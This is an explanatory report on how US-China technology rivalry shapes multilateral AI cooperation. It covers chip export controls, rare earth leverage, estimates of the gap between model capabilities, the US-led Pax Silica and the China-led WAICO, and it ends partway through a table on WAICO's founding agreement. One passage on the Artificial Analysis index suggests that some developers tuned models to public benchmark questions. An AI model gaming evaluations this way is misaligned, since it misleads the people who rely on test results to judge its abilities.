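# How US-China technology competition shapes multilateral cooperation on AI

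## What is the US-China technology rivalry, and what is multilateral AI cooperation?

The United States and China are the world's two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete over nearly everything that goes into it. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced computer chips to Chinese companies, and China has restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Firms from both countries compete for customers in the rest of the world, and the two governments' diplomats argue over which international bodies, if any, should set rules for AI. US officials often call this competition a race, though some researchers reject that word. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the official view in June 2026, saying that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," according to the trade bulletin of the Institute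 for China-America Studies in Washington (ICAS, 2026).

Multilateral cooperation means many states acting under common terms. On AI, it ranges from a short statement of shared intentions to an organisation with a treaty and a headquarters. Each power now has its own grouping. The United States launched Pax Silica, on AI and its supply chains, in December 2025. In July 2026, governments signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led body in Shanghai. Yet both countries still belong to the United Nations, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

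### The AI stack

The "AI stack" is the set of layers an AI service depends on: minerals, energy, chips, data centres, networks, models and applications. Neither the United States nor China controls all of them, so each can hurt the other by withholding something, and both have something to offer third countries.

China is strongest in the materials and energy at the bottom of the AI supply chain. Many countries have rare earth ore, but China refines most of the world's supply. Rare earths are seventeen metals used in the powerful magnets inside motors, disk drives and guidance systems. China also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in semiconductor components, optical systems and telecommunications equipment. It leads in energy infrastructure as well, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026),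 a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. Energy matters because a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city.

The United States has the advantage in chips. American companies, especially Nvidia, design the processors on which most advanced models run. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the fabrication, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands and memory from South Korea, so American control over chips depends on the cooperation of other governments. Chinese firms, led by Huawei, design their own AI chips but cannot buy the most advanced machines for producing them. Some are looking for alternatives. ICAS describes Dongfang Suanxin, a start-up that emerged in July 2026 with a plan to stack chips in three dimensions and use an entirely Chinese supply chain.

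The United States has far more private investment in AI than China, $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion in the Stanford figures, though only part of it pays for data centres. These figures also exclude Chinese state spending, so the real gap is probably smaller than 23 to one. Huawei and ZTE sell network equipment across much of the world, while the United States tries to keep it out. In late June 2026 Washington extended its import bans to older models of Chinese telecommunications and surveillance equipment.

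It is harder to judge which country leads in AI applications. The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and files 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents. Patent counts are a poor guide to quality, but the robot figure fits with China's position as the largest manufacturing country and its government's industrial policy of pushing AI into factories.

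### How far apart are the best models?

The leading American laboratories mostly sell access to models that run on servers they control. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai more often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run themselves. These models appeal to governments and companies that fear losing a foreign supplier. Price also adds to their appeal, and ICAS notes growing interest among Western businesses in Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as a cheaper alternative to American systems.

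Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models appear to conflict. In April 2026 Stanford put the difference between the best American and best Chinese model at 2.7 percent, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap has "closed almost completely". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. But Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. In its data, which run to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four. The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

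Both kinds of figure can be right, since a small gap in scores may reflect a long delay. Two students who score 96 and 98 on an easy exam may still differ widely on a hard one. A change to one well-known ranking gives this reading some support. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several parts of its index with harder tests and put 60 percent of the weight on tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had yet to be released, scored 46. The gap may have widened because harder questions spread the models out or because some developers had tuned their models to the public questions, and the index cannot distinguish between these explanations.

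The choice of test greatly affected how Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, compared with leading models. When it appeared in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its ranking in front-end coding, the writing of web pages and similar interfaces. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report by British and American government testers, then placed it significantly below the latest frontier models in its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

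Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, an average of four months behind the best closed ones across 2026. Together with the official estimate for DeepSeek, that suggests a lag of roughly four to eight months. This is long enough to matter for military and cyber uses, but a third country choosing a cheap model for its schools or tax office may never notice it.

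Part of the remaining dispute is about how Chinese firms keep up. In "distillation", a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which costs far less than building the larger model. The practice is legal and common in both countries, but the big American laboratories forbid it in their terms of service. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese firms of distillation on an industrial scale, and in June Anthropic made the same charge against Alibaba in a letter to US senators.

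### How export controls work

Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale or transfer of chips, machines, software or models abroad. In practice, the government lists controlled items, and exporters must apply for a license to send them to certain countries, to certain companies or for certain uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles license applications for chips. The outcome depends heavily on which review standard BIS applies. Under a "presumption of denial", it rejects an application unless the applicant can show why it should be approved. Under "case-by-case review", officials judge each sale on its merits.

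American rules also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the "foreign direct product rule", US law can cover a chip made in Taiwan if American technology or software was used to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups that receive better or worse treatment. China is in Country Group D:5, which contains countries under a US arms embargo. In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from two restrictive groups to a favoured one, which made more exemptions from licensing available (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

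The Biden administration introduced the first broad controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeats this point.

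In January 2025, days before leaving office, the same administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some AI models. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry had protested, as had allied governments that disliked their tier.

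The Trump administration then loosened some export controls and tightened others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. In June, the administration used export restrictions to cut off foreign access to an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for 18 days over fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Allies lost access too, and ICAS observes that Washington neither consulted nor warned them.

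The newest chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with remote access. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can still rent time on one, over the internet, in some other country's data centre. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send such chips to any data centre, anywhere, that it knows will supply large amounts of computing power to firms with headquarters in China or another D:5 country. (The text refers to "Super Intelligence", which since an executive order of 2026 is simply the federal government's term for AI.)

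Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "large" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, rates a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

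A second part of the rule affects relations with third countries more directly. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the chips might be passed on to China. Sales are exempt if the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered company and the exporter reports the sale. The bureau adds that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export system. The rule also deletes the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. Washington no longer uses a single ranking of the whole world, but it still decides country by country who gets chips easily. In 2026 it made access easier for the Emirates and harder for Singapore.

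These limits work against the administration's aim of having the world run on American technology, because every restriction makes the American offer a little less dependable for buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), affirms that aim alongside the new limits.

### China's leverage through rare earths

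China has its own licensing system, and its greatest leverage comes from refining. New refineries take years to build, so a manufacturer who cannot get a Chinese licence has few other suppliers. For a factory with a few weeks of stock, slow licensing has much the same effect as a ban, so Beijing does not need to declare one.

China introduced controls on certain rare earths in April 2025. In October it greatly widened them and added some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month and agreed on a one-year truce. China suspended the new measures, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The US suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

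Neither side wanted to resume the dispute when the one-year truce ran out. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reports that both governments formalised an extension on 9 November. China's pause on the rare earth curbs now lasts until 10 January 2027. *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that a separate suspension, covering gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials, now runs until 27 January. China has not repealed the restrictions, and because it renews the suspensions for only two months at a time, they could soon return.

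It is uncertain how much leverage China gets from its minerals. By mid-2026 the Commerce Department had delayed a blacklist of more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, which ICAS attributes to a wish to avoid escalation. But the remote-access rule took effect in November, the same week Trump and Xi met, and China still extended its second suspension a few days later. The minerals seem to have made Washington more careful about timing and targets, but they have not stopped it from tightening controls on chips.

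### The US AI Action Plan and international bodies

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, its main statement of AI policy. The plan has three parts, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in China Focus' 2026 essay contest, the third part tells federal agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter China's influence in the international bodies that deal with the technology. The second instruction requires continued participation in those bodies, since an agency cannot counter Chinese influence in a standards committee it has left.

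The administration opposes global rule-making with authority over American companies. In February 2025, the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which 61 countries and blocs supported. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China endorsed multilateral oversight at the same meeting. China Focus calls this a reversal of the roles the two countries had played two years before. That description fits the United States better than China, whose Global AI Governance Initiative had already asked for a larger UN role in October 2023.

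The two countries' positions largely follow from what each supplies in the AI stack. The United States has the scarcer goods, frontier models and chips, so it gains by choosing who receives them. China's models are cheaper and anyone can download them, so it gains from wide adoption. ICAS draws a similar contrast between managed access for selected partners and broad diffusion, and adds that each approach is meant to strengthen the country that promotes it.

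### Four forms of cooperation

Governments can cooperate on AI through several legal forms, which differ in how many states can join and how strictly they bind members.

| Form | Who may join | What binds the members | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral deal | Two governments | Usually political promises, which each side carries out through its own laws and can withdraw | The two leaders and their negotiators |
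| Plurilateral declaration | A group of states that the founders select | Usually no legal duty; the text states intentions | The participants by agreement, with the convening state setting much of the agenda |
| Treaty organisation | States that accept the founding agreement and meet its conditions | The agreement itself, under international law | The bodies that the agreement creates, under its voting rules |
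| Universal forum | Every UN member state | Very little; most resolutions only recommend | All members, by consensus or by vote |

The truce Trump and Xi reached in October 2025 is a bilateral deal, Pax Silica rests on a plurilateral declaration, and WAICO is a treaty organisation. The UN General Assembly is a universal forum in which each of 193 states has one vote.

An agreement's form is only a rough guide to its substance. A treaty can require little more of its members than attending meetings and paying dues. A non-binding declaration can matter a great deal if the state behind it controls something the others need. Governments can also take part in several forms of cooperation at once. In the same year, a government may sign an American declaration, join a Chinese organisation and vote at the United Nations in New York.

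The table does not include unofficial contacts. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of privately funded talks on AI since 2019 and produced a joint glossary of terms. Such contacts can help officials understand each other, but they cannot commit a government to anything.

### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
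| October 2022 | The United States introduces broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| November 2023 | Both powers sign the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain; Washington extends chip licensing to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule; Trump takes office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI safety |
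| February 2025 | The United States and Britain decline to sign the Paris summit declaration |
| April 2025 | China introduces controls on certain rare earths |
| 13 May 2025 | Washington announces the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| October 2025 | China widens its rare earth controls; Trump and Xi agree on a one-year truce |
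| December 2025 | The United States launches Pax Silica |
| January 2026 | Washington relaxes its review of some chip exports to China |
| June 2026 | The US government suspends foreign access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days |
| July 2026 | Governments sign the WAICO agreement in the same month that Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 |
| 9 November 2026 | Both governments extend the trade truce |
| 19 November 2026 | The US rule on remote access to chips takes effect, in the week of a Trump-Xi meeting |
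| 24 November 2026 | China extends its suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027 |
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit |

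## What does the US-led Pax Silica ask and offer?

Pax Silica is the US State Department's partnership with other governments to secure the materials, factories and networks that AI depends on. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, designed it. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material for silicon chips. Three short texts set out what the participants have agreed, and a different group of governments signed each one.

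| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Reducing dependence on unreliable suppliers throughout the AI stack |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity | June 2026 | 35 | Policies that favour the growth of AI over strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 | Shared definitions of what needs protection, and five working groups |

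### The founding declaration

The full text of the Pax Silica Declaration, about 500 words, accompanies the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Most of it consists of opinions and hopes rather than commitments a government could break. The signatories "recognize" that reliable supply chains are indispensable, "believe in" private enterprise, and "encourage" partnerships in every layer of the stack, from minerals and energy to models and software.

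The signatories go further in two places. They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which is the declaration's only statement of what they will do. They also "intend" to cooperate more closely on economic and national security, including "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices. The first promise commits them only to try, and the second lets each government judge what is appropriate. The declaration has no deadlines, budget or voting rules, and it does not define a trusted partner. Since American companies supply most of the chips and frontier models that the others want, Washington largely decides who qualifies.

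In return for access, the declaration asks members to buy less from unreliable suppliers, watch foreign investment more closely and act together against dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices. It also asks them to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. At an event hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, Helberg divided the work into "policy and projects". The policy work covers infrastructure, technology and dumping. The projects, which involve money and land, are handled through separate arrangements.

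### The statement on AI Opportunity

The second text is about how governments treat AI at home. Governments signed it at the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) counts 35 countries and regions, and describes the statement mildly as a shared understanding on promoting innovation and cooperating on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it more strongly, as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds the aims of wider access to AI and better digital infrastructure.

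None of these accounts mentions a law that a signatory must repeal or may not pass. The statement seems to record a preference for light regulation. Other governments can cite it to a signatory later, but they cannot enforce it.

At least ten of the 35 had not signed the founding declaration, so agreeing to this text does not make a government a member of Pax Silica. The statement has much less to do with China than the other two texts. It is more relevant to the European Union, whose AI Act is the best-known example of the strict regulation that Washington dislikes. The US government has long criticised the EU's approach and hopes to use Pax Silica to promote friendlier rules, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), published by the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网).

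### The San Francisco Declaration

In November, Helberg invited the early members to a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco, where ten governments signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's release, the signatories agree that economic security is fundamental to national security and describe two kinds of asset that need protection.

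"Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities that are essential to AI supply chains. The category covers technologies whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could give those actors a significant military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or otherwise endanger national and economic security. The leverage criterion matters most because it extends the definition well beyond weapons. A method of refining gallium might qualify simply because other countries would depend on whoever controlled it.

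"Critical infrastructure" means the physical and digital systems that support these supply chains and other essential services, including ports, transport, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The concern is that disruption, hostile control or a data leak could seriously harm a country's economy or essential services. A container terminal run by a Chinese operator or a telephone network built by Huawei could fit this description.

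These definitions are much looser than those in an export rule. The remote-access rule has a numerical threshold, but there is no way to calculate whether a technology is "sensitive" in the San Francisco sense.

The ten governments did not agree on a common list of controlled goods or on joint export controls against China, as 凤凰网 points out. Each keeps its own list and licensing office. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the text as political cooperation, with no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations.

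Still, the text goes further than the founding declaration of December 2025, in which the signatories said only that they understood the importance of cooperating on enforcement. They now call for stronger enforcement of national policies. An American official who wants Japan to block the sale of a machine can point out that the Japanese government has already agreed what kinds of technology need protecting. The State Department calls the result "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

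The five proposed working groups would cover pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in major industries, supply chains across the AI stack, "safe harbours and supply chain security hubs", and security and resilience. Radar Digital takes the hubs to be secure places for investment and supply, which would fit the industrial site that Washington plans in the Philippines. A common control list, if one ever emerges, would most likely start in the supply-chain and security groups. But the governments have left open how they will carry any of this out, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

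### Who has signed, and why the counts differ

| Date | New signatories of the founding declaration | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| By mid-May 2026 | Further members | 14 |
| Late June 2026 | Ten, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama | 24 |
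| By August 2026 | | 25 |

Finland and Sweden also joined at some point before the June summit.

Published lists of the founders differ because some governments attended the first summit without signing the declaration. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), a notice for an event with Helberg, names the seven governments that signed on 12 December. *Pax Silica*, by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, lists nine members, adding the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. Both attended in December without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. The Emirates signed in January and the Netherlands in June. Elcano also dates the declaration to 11 December, when Japan and the United States signed a separate joint statement.

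Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) gives a still higher figure of eleven signatories at the start of the initiative. That is probably a total from early 2026 rather than the number at the December launch.

Pax Silica's reported membership changed from day to day in June. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that Helberg expected five more countries to join by the end of the week, bringing the total to 24. MLex counted ten new countries that week, which fits a rise from 14 to 24. A report of 22 members may therefore have been correct when it was written. ITIF's August figure of 25 may include one later member, or it may include the EU itself, which is not a country. The European Commission signed on the EU's behalf in June, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica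 declaration* (2026) lists stronger silicon supply chains and new business for European firms among the reasons for signing.

Ten governments signed the San Francisco accord, according to the State Department's list. They are the seven original signatories of Pax Silica plus Qatar, the Emirates and India, which were the next three to join. None of the later members signed. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) incorrectly gives nine, following an early Financial Times story.

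Washington had also wanted some Europeans at the ceremony. Three days before it, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported complaints from EU countries about vague definitions and the risk to their freedom to regulate. According to 凤凰网, they wanted objective criteria for what counts as sensitive because loose wording might let Washington press them into new restrictions. Some of them also remembered the AI Diffusion Rule, which had put EU members into different tiers even though they share a single market.

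They also disagreed about what to call AI. The Trump administration wanted the declaration to say "Super Intelligence", its official term for AI, while EU law regulates "artificial intelligence". The Commission asked for an explanatory note, and the final text has a footnote saying that for some participants "Super Intelligence" means "artificial intelligence".

EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate only on 11 November, and it did not get permission to sign in time for the ceremony on the 15th. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign later that week. There is no sign that they did. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine partners. Bureaucracy Times gave the same number in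 an article published on 3 December but dated 17 November. Neither article is strong evidence, since both may describe only the original ceremony. But the State Department would have had good reason to announce four European signatures, which would have been a success for it.

### What members receive

The founding declaration's main offer is access to American technology, but members' access has been uneven. Washington eased restrictions on chip exports to the Emirates six months after they joined, but tightened them for Singapore, one of the first seven signatories, four days after it signed the San Francisco text. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, in the month of the second summit, also applied to members. Membership may help a government make its case in Washington, but it does not entitle members to chips or models.

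What members can expect depends largely on bilateral talks. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, from ORF America, a Washington think tank with Indian roots, describes a hub-and-spoke model in which all members sign the same declaration and the United States then makes a separate deal with each one based on what that country can supply. The United Arab Emirates has such a deal, the AI Acceleration Partnership, which Helberg singled out for praise at the June summit, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The model is flexible, but it leaves each country to bargain alone with the much larger United States.

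The State Department also said on 26 March 2026 that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and the infrastructure of chip supply chains. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. The department said it would work with Congress on the allocation. Bureaucracy Times searched the records but could not establish how much of the money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

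Even if Washington pays the full $250 million, the fund is small for this industry, at less than a thousandth of the yearly private investment in American AI that Stanford reported. It could help one or two refineries find other backers, but it could not replace China's refining capacity.

The largest project so far is a planned industrial site of about 4,000 acres in the Philippines, which would focus on robotics, critical minerals and rare earth processing. The State Department would hold the land as diplomatic property, and private companies would develop it. Helberg wants the site to cover its own costs and serve as a model for others. He presents the reliance on private firms as the difference between Pax Silica and China's Belt and Road Initiative, under which the Chinese state has financed ports, railways and power stations abroad.

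Many Filipinos oppose the site, which Maxwell (2026) compares in area to 3,000 football fields. Her article, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports that protesters gathered outside the US embassy in Manila in August and that tens of thousands were demonstrating by the time of the San Francisco signing. The project may also have a military side. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* argues that Pax Silica could change regional security arrangements, using the Philippines as its example.

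The other project would screen cargo, starting in Panama. On 12 August the State Department invited bids to build a platform for what it calls the Silicon Highway. The platform would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use cryptography to confirm that each shipment matches its documents. An AI system would then estimate each shipment's risk. Qualifying cargo would go through faster, and inspectors could spend their time on the rest. National customs officers would still make the legal decisions.

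Under official notice DFOP0019193, the department expects to make up to three awards of at most $50 million each. It told applicants that the amount covers both the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries. The public listing shows estimated total funding of $0, which Bureaucracy Times treats as a discrepancy the department should clear up, not as proof that the money is missing. Applicants had eight days to bid. By 17 November, the outlet had been unable to confirm a winner or a start date.

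Faster customs clearance could be worth a lot to chip companies, whose products are small, expensive and needed quickly, but it requires someone to decide which shippers to trust. The department has not settled several details, including the technical standard, and it is not yet clear who may see the data or how a company could challenge a wrong assessment.

### Competition with China

Neither the founding declaration nor the San Francisco text names China, but their wording closely follows American complaints about it. US officials use "overcapacity" and "unfair dumping" to describe Chinese industry. "Excessive dependencies" describes a factory's reliance on Chinese rare earths, and for Washington, the "trusted" networks that members want to build are networks without Huawei or ZTE. The concern about economic leverage in San Francisco followed a year in which China had shown that its mineral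 licences gave it such leverage.

The projects have the same emphasis. The fund and the Philippine site are meant to build up the lower layers of the stack, where China leads. The cargo platform could help officials detect chips being shipped to prohibited buyers. The Atlantic Council describes the initiative as a coalition to compete with China on AI supply chains. Carnegie Endowment (2026), analyzing India's decision to join, sees an effort to spread the American technology stack and thereby contain Chinese technology.

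Leaving out China's name helps every signatory, because a government can join without publicly declaring itself against its largest trading partner. The omission probably suits the United States too, since it signed the San Francisco text six days after extending its trade truce with Beijing.

Besides competing with China, the United States wants customers for its AI companies and fewer regulations restricting them. It would want both even if China had no AI industry. These commercial aims are why the June statement fits easily into an initiative about supply chains.

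### Criticism of the initiative

Pax Silica's founding declaration is a political statement and not legally binding, as the European Commission confirmed when it joined. Critics often raise this weakness first, but it also helped Pax Silica grow. A treaty would have needed ratification in many capitals and would probably not have gained 25 signatures within eight months. Washington can reward cooperation through its export licences whether or not a text is binding. The weakness matters more for the other members, who cannot hold the United States to its offer of access.

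A second complaint is that Pax Silica has produced little so far. A year after the launch, the public record contains three texts, a fund without a confirmed budget, a contested site and a cargo project without a known contractor. Helberg instructed US embassies early on to turn the declaration into projects. Because refineries and factories take years to build, it is fair to expect proof of funding by now, but not finished plants. The Senate Appropriations Committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, although the request appears in explanatory material for the 2027 budget, not in an enacted law.

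ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* warns that Pax Silica could duplicate existing work. The United States already belonged to the Minerals Security Partnership, with 14 countries and the EU, and to a minerals effort with Australia, India and Japan. The think tank wants Pax Silica to absorb or at least connect such schemes. This seems sensible, because several of the same governments would otherwise discuss the same minerals in separate groups.

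The choice of members has also puzzled observers. Despite its chip factories, Taiwan came to the first summit only as a guest, along with Canada, the EU and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports the longer list of participants from that day. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, did not sign until June. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is among the ten that signed the declaration on protecting sensitive technology in San Francisco, although both have some of the most sensitive technology.

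Washington can still reach both through its export rules and direct talks, so the gap may matter little in practice. But it suggests that membership of the San Francisco group reflects who joined early more than who matters to the supply chain.

The most serious objection concerns dependence on the United States. According to Tao, Euronews reported that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe" and saw a conflict with the EU's aim of relying less on foreign technology, including American technology. Ding Chun, a scholar of Europe at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times that members might have to accept American restrictions and buy more American products. The Global Times has an interest in discouraging Europeans from joining, but the suspension of Claude Fable 5 gave the argument some force, since a country that replaces Chinese suppliers with American ones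 can still be cut off.

Elcano adds that Europe has weakened its own position because, without a common semiconductor policy, it cannot bargain well with the crucial bottleneck it controls through ASML. The dispute over the San Francisco definitions suggests that EU governments can resist when they act together, though they missed the ceremony as a result.

### Beijing's objection and the American reply

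China objects to Pax Silica's format as well as its content. On 16 November the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and rejected ideological lines and closed, exclusive "small circles", according to the financial news site Jinrongjie (金融界) in *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026). Science and Technology Daily argued that AI depends on shared code, hardware from many countries and varied markets, so excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the excluding countries' companies of customers.

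The cost argument is sound but incomplete. Refineries built outside China will produce more expensive metal than Chinese ones, at least for some years. Members are in effect paying for insurance against China cutting off their supply, and whether the price is reasonable depends on how likely they think that is. China's controls on mineral exports have made them think it more likely.

The State Department says Pax Silica isolates nobody and only coordinates partners who want to stay competitive. The founding declaration partly supports this, as it does not forbid trade with China, and members such as South Korea and Singapore trade heavily with China. But calling some suppliers trusted implies that others are not, and the founders decide which suppliers qualify. The State Department's claim would also be hard to defend if Washington sent partners a letter, so far only a draft, telling them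 to choose between the American and Chinese groupings.

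## What does the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization ask and offer?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is, on paper, quite different from Pax Silica. Governments join by signing and ratifying a treaty, any state may apply, and the members are supposed to run the organisation together through a council. In practice, China proposed it, hosts it in Shanghai and has done nearly all the work of setting it up. By mid-November 2026, it had 38 signatories but was not yet operating.

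### From the 2023 initiative to the signing

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a non-binding list of principles that China put forward on its own. Two of them laid the groundwork for WAICO, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. One is respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI. The other is that countries should develop AI as a global public good, under the UN, and narrow the gap between those with the technology and those without it. The sovereignty principle appeals to governments, including China's, that do not want outsiders judging how they use AI at home.

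Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and diplomatic meeting in Shanghai. He spoke of open, inclusive and equitable development, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The White House had published its AI Action Plan three days earlier, and some of the press treated the proposal as part of US-China competition. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* called it a counterweight to Western rule-making and listed training, research partnerships and shared open-source models among its attractions.

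Xi took the idea to the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn, days after he and Trump agreed on their trade truce in the same country. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present.

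The treaty went from proposal to signature in ten days less than a year. That is fast for a treaty, probably in part because this one requires little of its signatories.

### What the agreement contains

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article.

| Article | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes | Human-centred AI available to all; an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing it; a narrower "AI divide"; joint work on risks |
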